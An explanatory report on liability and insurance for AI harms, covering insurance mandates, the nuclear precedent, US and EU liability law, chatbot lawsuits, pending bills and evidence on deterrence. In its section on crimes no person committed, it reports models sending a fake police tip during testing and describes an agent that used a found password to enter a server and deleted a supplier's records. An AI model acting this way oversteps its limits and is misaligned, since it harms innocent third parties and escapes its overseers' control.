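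Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tries to explain when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Insurers can learn about small, frequent losses from claims as they come in, but they have to study the causes of a catastrophe before one happens. Specialist insurers tend to do this better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, seem to do it best.

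Competition among insurers can weaken their efforts to reduce AI risk. If one insurer pays for research that makes AI models safer, its rivals can offer lower premiums to the same developers without having paid for the research. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep more of the benefit.

Liability insurers can also have the same reason as their customers to hide evidence instead of preventing accidents. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that cyber insurers helped companies hire lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. Clear and strict liability leaves less room for this because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency leaves out this reason to prefer strict liability.

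Insurers can set the right price for a whole market without rewarding individual customers for being careful. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32% of their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to judge how safe each AI company's technology is. Trout accepts that they may have to base premiums on things like a company's size and where customers use its products. Such premiums could discourage a developer from deploying a model too widely, but wouldn't reward it for making the model safer.

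Insurers do worst with dangers they have not thought of. They had not priced in the risk of attacks like those of September 11, 2001, and many property insurers were unprepared for claims over business closures during the Covid pandemic. Life insurers, who routinely plan for pandemics, coped fairly well. An insurer that studies AI disasters in advance might therefore be useful even if its estimates are rough.

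Trout recommends requiring only the leading developers to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer that it doesn't own. Individual insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers provide joint cover if the developers didn't form one. Trout thinks a broader requirement of perhaps $100 million per company would achieve much less, because insurers would spread their attention over many firms and ordinary accidents.

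But $2 billion of cover would pay for only 1% of the losses from a $200 billion disaster. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, the cover adds $20 million a year to what a developer expects to pay. The plan would have to work mainly through inspections, safety conditions and shared research rather than the premium. Trout seems to accept this, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents. This doubt is an intuition rather than evidence, but it fits Trout's view that competition and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than limited assets do.

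### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI. Trout reports that brokers generally expect them to cover the AI losses that have occurred so far, such as those from false chatbot answers. They are less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, even if it leads to dozens of lawsuits.

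Since 2025, insurers have also started to exclude claims involving AI. The law firm Hunton described a "continued proliferation" of such exclusions in May 2025. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies covering company directors and professional errors. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, then prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. Insurers have had the option of adding these since January 2026.

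These insurance exclusions give a company that can afford to pay for its own accidents more reason to prevent them. When a company is close to insolvency, though, victims lose money they would have received, and the company loses an insurer that might have insisted on safeguards.

Catastrophes may go uninsured partly because insurers know too little about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of losses beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Better research could improve their expertise, but it would not give them the money to pay for a $200 billion disaster.

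### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover a reactor accident on its own. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the system that developed from it, a reactor's operator gives up most of its legal defences after a serious accident, so its liability is close to strict. The operator's cover extends to anyone else who is liable, including suppliers, so in practice the operator is responsible for nearly all claims. The law also requires insurance and caps total liability.

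The operator of each American nuclear reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The government originally promised to pay part of the cost, but Congress phased out that commitment as the industry's shared fund grew.

The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored its warnings, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private cover, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after inspections. But the federal regulator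 also licenses and inspects every reactor, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to liability and insurance.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for the most advanced AI models. It would cover events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a developer can usually prevent such events more cheaply than anyone else, particularly when its AI acts with little human supervision. The weakness of making only the developer liable is that a deployer who gives an AI agent access to a power grid would no longer pay for the consequences.

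Critics regard liability caps as a subsidy. If a $200 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a $20 billion cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear an average of $1.8 billion a year in harm. The developer can then charge too little for its product and sell too much of it.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above the developer's assets and backed by compulsory insurance would make it pay more than it does now. This is true of the developer with $10 billion, which expects to pay $100 million a year without the cap and insurance and would pay a $200 million premium with them. But a company with $300 billion would otherwise expect to pay the full $2 billion a year, so the same cap cuts its expected payment by 90%.

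A higher cap would reduce this discount. Trout's 2024 paper suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. Less development may be the right result if the expected harm exceeds the benefits. A $200 billion cap would be ten times what Trout later estimated one company could insure. The government could cover the difference, but unless it charged riskier developers more, the subsidy would come from taxpayers instead. Trout's 2025 article notes that governments are bad at setting rates by risk, and that the federal nuclear and terrorism schemes charged essentially flat rates.

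Trout also defends the cap as a way to keep the risk insurable and premiums affordable. But insurance policies have their own limits, so an insurer can sell $20 billion of cover to a developer whose liability has no cap. The developer's own assets would remain at risk for anything above that. Congress could therefore copy the nuclear system's compulsory insurance and shared inspections without capping what the richest developers owe.

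## What AI liability law covers and leaves out

A developer's money and insurance help victims only if the law makes the developer liable. In the United States, most claims over AI harm rely on negligence or product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. The European Union has a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The table shows how each regime treats each kind of harm when that harm occurs alone.

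| Harm | US negligence | US product liability | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury to a user | Recoverable. Obstacles are proof of breach and the user's own fault | Recoverable if the model is a product and has a defect | Recoverable, including medically recognised psychological injury |
| Bodily injury to a bystander | Recoverable, but a user's misuse may break the chain of causation | Same conditions, and the same problem with misuse | Recoverable. A third party's misuse does not reduce liability for a defect |
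| Property and data loss | Property recoverable. Courts disagree about data | Same, but not damage to the product itself | Recoverable for private property and data. Business data excluded |
| Financial loss | Usually blocked by the economic loss rule | Usually blocked by the same rule | Not recoverable |
| Emotional distress | Rarely recoverable, because the duty of care is narrow | Rarely recoverable | Not recoverable unless it amounts to a medical condition |
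| Discrimination | Not usually. Victims rely on civil rights statutes | Not recoverable | Not recoverable. Victims rely on equality law |
| Dispersed harm | Recoverable only for recognised losses that victims can trace and afford to sue over | Same | Same, though consumer groups can sue on victims' behalf |
| Catastrophe | Recoverable for injury and property damage, until the money runs out | Same | Same, with no cap on liability |

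The table simplifies the law of 50 American states and 27 European countries. Other laws also fill some of the gaps. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a federal court in California let job applicants bring discrimination claims against a company whose software screens candidates for many employers. The court accepted that the company might count as the employers' agent under civil rights law.

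The supplier in the coding agent example has poor prospects of compensation under all three regimes. An American court might decide that deleted order records are not property, in which case the economic loss rule would probably defeat the claim. The directive excludes the supplier on two grounds, since it compensates only human beings and does not cover data used for work.

### Proving that a developer was careless

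The law is most generous to people who suffer bodily injury, but they still have to prove their claims. A negligence plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Breach is often the hardest to prove, because the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. A court can order the developer to hand over documents, but usually only after the case survives a motion to dismiss, and the plaintiff then needs experts to interpret them.

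*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, arguing that the app drew children into intense relationships with chatbots and lacked adequate safeguards. In May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the negligence and product liability claims continue. The judge accepted that the company might have created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, which was enough to establish a duty at that stage. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the death.

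*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in California. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing to release the model ahead of a competitor. OpenAI denied liability that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

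As of December 2025, no court had ruled on whether a chatbot company was liable in a case of this kind (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued the company separately, using the same lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

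Settlements can deter too, but when the terms are secret, other developers learn little about what a similar failure would cost them. They also learn nothing about what care a court would have required.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability can spare the plaintiff some of this work. If a factory leaves a screw out of a car, the manufacturer is liable for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. But most complaints about AI models concern their design, and many American courts find a design defective only if the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. That test weighs the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent, much as Hand's formula does. Treating a model as a product therefore makes liability less strict than the name suggests and, like negligence, does little to limit how widely people use the model.

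American product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers the book as an object but not the ideas in it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the decision in *Garcia* as part of a trend towards seeing AI systems as products. Still, the judge drew a line similar to the one in *Winter*, allowing the claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

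It is often unclear which side of that line a claim falls on. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the wrong answer resembles the error in the encyclopedia. But the victim could also complain that the developer designed the chatbot to identify mushrooms from blurred photographs without expressing doubt, which resembles a defect in an app. A good lawyer can describe many wrong answers as design defects, and appeals courts have not yet decided how far to accept that argument.

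Ramakrishnan identifies other cases that product liability fits badly, including models that a developer gives away as open source or uses only internally. A developer that hasn't supplied a model to anyone has not sold a product in the ordinary sense, even if the model escapes and damages other people's systems.

### When a user misuses the model

Developers can also argue that the person who misused their model is the real cause of the harm. Someone else's deliberate wrong, called a superseding cause, sometimes breaks the chain of causation between a careless defendant and the victim. It generally doesn't break the chain if the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' room keys lying about can't escape liability just because a thief used one.

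A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University tests how this applies to chatbots. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The result may depend on what he told ChatGPT, since OpenAI's argument seems strong if he asked only general questions about guns but is much weaker if he described his plan.

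American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, which relieved others of liability for the death. They made exceptions for defendants, such as hospitals, that had taken responsibility for the person's safety. A chatbot company may look more like a hospital if it presents its product as a companion that cares about the user.

Either extreme would give developers poor incentives. If misuse always broke the chain of causation, usually nobody would pay for the harm when a terrorist used a model, and if it never did, the developer might have to pay for harm that it could not have reduced without making the model useless. Making liability depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable is a reasonable compromise, but like the state-of-mind rules in defamation, it can discourage developers from studying their models' risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society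 relies on developers to discover new risks.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, only the user is liable. The protection does not extend to anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A chatbot usually composes its answers, so its developer probably helps create them and has no immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on the law in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. Courts could still disagree about whether Section 230 protects summaries that stay close to their sources.

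Even if Section 230 doesn't protect AI developers, it still limits whom victims can sue, because it generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If users spread a chatbot's false claim about a medicine across several websites, an injured patient who can't trace the claim back to the chatbot could sue only those users, who probably have little money.

German law seems stricter than American law on AI errors. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of Google's own business. The court rejected Google's defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check for themselves. When an American court ruled against Mark Walters in his defamation suit, it gave weight to warnings that AI can be wrong.

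### Crimes that no person committed

Some of what AI agents do would be a crime if a person did it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, whose case for AI liability appeared earlier, told reporters that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law".

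Suppose an AI model sends the police a fake tip, and they question an innocent shopkeeper, who loses a day's trade and sleeps badly for a month. If an employee of the developer had knowingly sent the tip as part of the job, the shopkeeper could probably have sued the employee and perhaps the company. But because a model sent it, there may be no person who intended anything. Negligence law usually excludes both the lost trade and the poor sleep, since the shopkeeper suffered no physical injury or property damage. Product liability is unlikely to help if the model was still in testing.

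Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would help the shopkeeper. First, courts would extend the developer's duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, they would adopt a malfunction rule like the one in product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect.

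The wider duty might also help the supplier, because an agent that uses a password it found to enter a stranger's server behaves rather like a hacker. If the agent had instead miscounted the supplier's orders and caused the same financial loss, the duty probably would not apply. That is an odd result for deterrence, since the harm is equal. But the distinction keeps the number of new claims manageable, and judges may find it easier to accept than abolishing the economic loss rule for software.

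The malfunction rule addresses the difficulty of proving breach, but it does not make liability strict. A jury could still decide that the developer took reasonable care. The developer would have a strong reason to keep good records of its testing, because it would need them to persuade the jury.

### Whether ordinary tort law copes

Herbosch, who compares AI accidents to medical malpractice, thinks existing tort law can handle most of them. The Trump administration also prefers existing law, for more political reasons. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle how careful AI companies must be or who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes.

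*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) takes the opposite view and calls for changes that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

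Much of this disagreement comes from considering different harms. Herbosch's patient and cyclist have bodily injuries, so the law recognises their losses and the main difficulty is proof. Weil warns about agents that break into computers or deceive people, whose victims may lose only money or data. Tort law could handle the bodily injuries quite well but these other losses badly.

Herbosch and Weil would still disagree about bodily injuries from failures that nobody knew how to prevent. Weil thinks negligence can't cover these injuries, and a flexible judge can't do much about that without turning negligence into strict liability. Such failures might be rare for today's diagnostic systems, but they are harder to dismiss for agents that surprise even their developers.

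### Europe's new directive

The EU's directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or provides it over the internet. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for a defect even without proof that it was careless. Software that people develop and share outside commercial activity is exempt.

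The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. A victim with one of these losses can also claim the financial losses that follow, such as lost wages, and compensation for distress where national law allows it. Pure financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves support a claim.

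The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

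If an AI heating controller runs a boiler until it sets fire to a house, the owner can point to an obvious malfunction and to a fire that such a malfunction would typically cause. The company must then offer another explanation. A chatbot's harmful conversation with a teenager is less obviously a malfunction. For such cases, the directive also requires the court to presume a defect or causal link that the victim can show is likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. This should help with opaque models, but national judges could easily disagree about what counts as "likely" or "excessively difficult".

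EU product liability law may also leave out harm caused by a chatbot's bad advice. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's top court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive counts AI systems as products but does not count information as one, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot that gave the same advice was defective software or a source of bad information.

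A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge at that time, even if the company did not have it. This defence could still excuse the surprising failures that worry Weil, although member states may remove it for some products. A company that keeps control of its software through updates remains responsible for defects those updates introduce, which matters for AI models because developers change them so often.

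The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to change their laws. Germany's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law to match the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies them, so for a while courts may have to work out which version of a model caused the damage.

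### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

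Those rules would have helped victims whom the product directive leaves out, such as a borrower rejected by a lender's model because of her ethnic origin, or a business that loses its records. They could also have helped victims sue a deployer or professional user, since the product directive mainly targets manufacturers. These victims must now rely on national law and its ordinary rules of proof, which vary by country.

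The withdrawn proposal would have made existing national claims easier to prove, but it would not have created a right to compensation for these losses. If a country's law did not compensate a financial loss, the loss would have stayed uncompensated. The proposal would therefore have narrowed Europe's gap for harms like these without closing it.

### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would close particular gaps, but none is law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Drug and Device Law Blog lists four grounds for suing under it: negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according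 to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The draft would also override state rules on AI, so its effect would depend on which state claims survived.

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft in October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that a developer breached a duty of care.

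Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

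For developers, this is close to a negligence rule, so it doesn't go as far as Trahan's draft. But it could make a large difference to victims with no physical damage. The hacking law already lets some victims recover the cost of repairing their systems and restoring their data if losses reach $5,000 in a year. If the bill keeps that remedy and removes the need to prove intent, the supplier could sue over its deleted records without having to overcome the economic loss rule. The bill wouldn't help the shopkeeper, because a fake tip to the police isn't hacking.

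### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two bills for state legislators to adopt. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer that blamed somebody else for altering its model would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count. Courts would consider the quality of testing, protection against misuse, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time.

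The bill would also discourage developers from keeping few records. They would have to preserve test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that they would have hurt its case. This rule is less sweeping than strict liability, but it addresses missing evidence, a practical obstacle to almost every claim in the table.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for the worst events. These include at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries could come from separate incidents over 12 months involving one developer's models. The bill could therefore cover scattered deaths whose pattern no single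 lawsuit would reveal, although each family that sued would still have to prove what caused the death.

The thresholds create a sudden jump in liability. A developer would be strictly liable for an accident that killed 100 people, but if it killed 99, the victims' families might have to prove negligence. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, so it does little about those that could not pay the damages from a disaster. Making every developer that contributed to the model jointly liable would help if one of them could pay.

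Both bills would void contract terms that force victims into private arbitration or make deployers cover a developer's liability. The ban on indemnities would stop large developers from shifting their liability to smaller customers. The ban on forced arbitration is legally weaker after *Concepcion*, because federal arbitration law can override state rules of this kind.

Congress could also block such laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal bill that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. The bill might well override a state law that declared AI development abnormally dangerous. It probably would not override ordinary negligence law, because that law applies to everyone.

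### State shields and safe harbours

No state appears to have given AI developers general immunity from tort suits. Some proposals would give developers some legal protection if their AI systems passed safety checks by private bodies called independent verification organisations. Virginia has a law on these organisations, but it only orders a study of the idea, according to DLA Piper.

Texas has enacted a narrower safe harbour. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following recognised federal guidance on managing AI risk. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The defence applies to those enforcement actions, so it does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

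Since January 2026, California, by contrast, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their claims, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and who else was at fault.

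## Evidence that liability changes how careful firms are

Gaps in liability law matter for safety only if firms respond to what they expect to pay. Nearly all the evidence on whether they do comes from outside AI. Most of it compares places where the law changed with places where it didn't, which can mislead if something else changed at the same time.

### Companies that can leave the bill unpaid

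In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) tested the theory of judgment-proof firms using a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on who pays to clean up toxic sites. Before the ruling, when a subsidiary polluted land and became insolvent, some federal courts made its parent company pay for the cleanup if the parent had enough control over the subsidiary. Others did so only in unusual cases, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader approach, so a parent now pays only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form. The ruling gave parents new protection in areas with about half of the plants in the study.

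Over the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in those areas released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to plants elsewhere. They also became 15–17% less likely to change their equipment or processes to reduce pollution. Production and employment did not measurably change, so the ruling seems to have made plants less careful rather than more active. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling.

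A regional boom or a change in local attitudes could have produced the same pattern. Akey and Appel therefore compared plants in different areas that belonged to the same parent company. They also looked at plants with no parent company, which the ruling could not affect, and found no increase in pollution at those plants. Some doubts remain because plants report their own emissions and the country has only eleven of these court regions. With so few regions, the study has far fewer independent comparisons than the thousands of plants in it.

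In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a change in the opposite direction. A small oil company can pump a well dry and go bankrupt before paying to plug it, and the unplugged well can then leak. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the driller can't. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not delay the requirement by choosing a later month.

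The smallest drillers left the industry in large numbers, while the largest hardly reacted. The table shows exit rates for drillers that were already producing before 1997.

| Size of driller, by output | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
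| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Together, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is the least secure because it rests on state totals for a rare event. The main threat to the other results is that Texas changed eight other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but most changes concerned paperwork, wording or tax credits.

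Only part of these large improvements came from drillers becoming more careful. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. Insurers also based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. The Texas law therefore combined greater ability to pay with screening by insurers, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

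Experiments can separate these effects, but they are less realistic. Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2014), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, had participants play firms that could pay to make an accident less likely. They varied both the liability rule and whether the firm could afford full damages. Strict liability and negligence increased prevention by about the same amount compared with no liability. Limited ability to pay made no difference, as the theory had predicted for the sums involved, so the result is weak evidence about firms facing ruinous losses. Participants often paid for safety even when they faced no liability, so liability increased prevention by less than the theory predicted. Participants playing for small sums may care more about avoiding harm to others than a company with shareholders would.

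### Doctors and damage caps

Researchers have studied medical malpractice far more than pollution, with less consistent results. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied what happened to patients in those states' hospitals. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version for the legal website Jotwell, reports that preventable injuries rose by 10–15% compared with 26 states that adopted no caps in those years. The extra injuries were usually not life-threatening, and they increased gradually after the caps took effect.

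Engstrom found the result somewhat surprising because careless doctors already paid so little. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. Insurance usually pays the claims that succeed, and an individual doctor's premium doesn't normally depend on past claims. A cap that slightly lowers a doctor's already tiny expected payment shouldn't have much effect. Hospitals may have responded instead, or doctors may react to how threatening the legal climate feels. Zabinski and Black also accept that some other change in health care or regulation in those five states could have caused the result.

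In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied patients who cannot sue for malpractice. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either place, which let the researchers account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that doctors spent about 5% less on hospital patients who could not sue and ordered 22% fewer diagnostic tests for them. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

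These studies conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Gruber's main measures could miss the non-fatal injuries that Zabinski and Black counted. The military patients were also healthier than average, and military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, which may give them less reason to order extra tests. Most importantly, patients who can't sue share a base hospital with patients who can. If the threat of lawsuits makes the hospital improve its infection control, both groups benefit, and comparing them won't detect the improvement. The military study is therefore good evidence about decisions that doctors make for one patient at a time, but much weaker evidence about precautions that protect everybody. Many of an AI developer's precautions protect all users at once, because one model serves millions of people.

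The wider literature gives deterrence only modest support. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally don't make patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, but the tables include studies on both sides. Most of the studies of care quality found no clear effect, either because there was none or because the data were too noisy to show one. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* estimates from damage caps and similar reforms that the present malpractice system improves care modestly at most.

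In the same research, the standard of care had a clearer effect. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, when the law required more of doctors, several measures of quality improved in areas with poor care but not in areas where care was already good. This fits the earlier point that the standard a court sets can matter more than the size of the award.

Findings about caps also depend heavily on statistical choices. Donohue and Ho showed in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims* that small changes to the model can greatly change the results of the usual method. Zabinski and Black's estimate deserves some of the same caution because it covers only five states that adopted caps.

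### Drivers and product makers

No-fault insurance laws changed liability for a much larger group. Under these laws, injured drivers collect from their own insurer and have limited rights to sue whoever hit them. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared American states that adopted such laws with states that did not, and estimated that the reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. States choose their own insurance laws, so those that adopted no-fault rules may have differed in other ways that affect road deaths. These laws also generally allow lawsuits over deaths, which makes an effect on fatal crashes harder to explain.

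Other research on no-fault laws has produced mixed results. Engstrom notes that some studies of New Zealand and Quebec, which went further and abolished most suits over car accidents, found a marked rise in deaths. Several studies of American states found no effect. Drivers are also an imperfect test of whether liability deters carelessness, because careless drivers risk their own lives, which should matter more to them than a lawsuit.

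Less liability may sometimes save lives. Rubin and Shepherd studied accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in American states from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that reforms limiting tort suits were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths overall, although one type of reform was associated with more deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people bought more of them. People may also have become more careful because they expected less compensation. These are broad correlations between state laws and death rates, which many other factors affect. But if either explanation is right, a study of only how carefully firms behave could miss part of liability's effect on safety.

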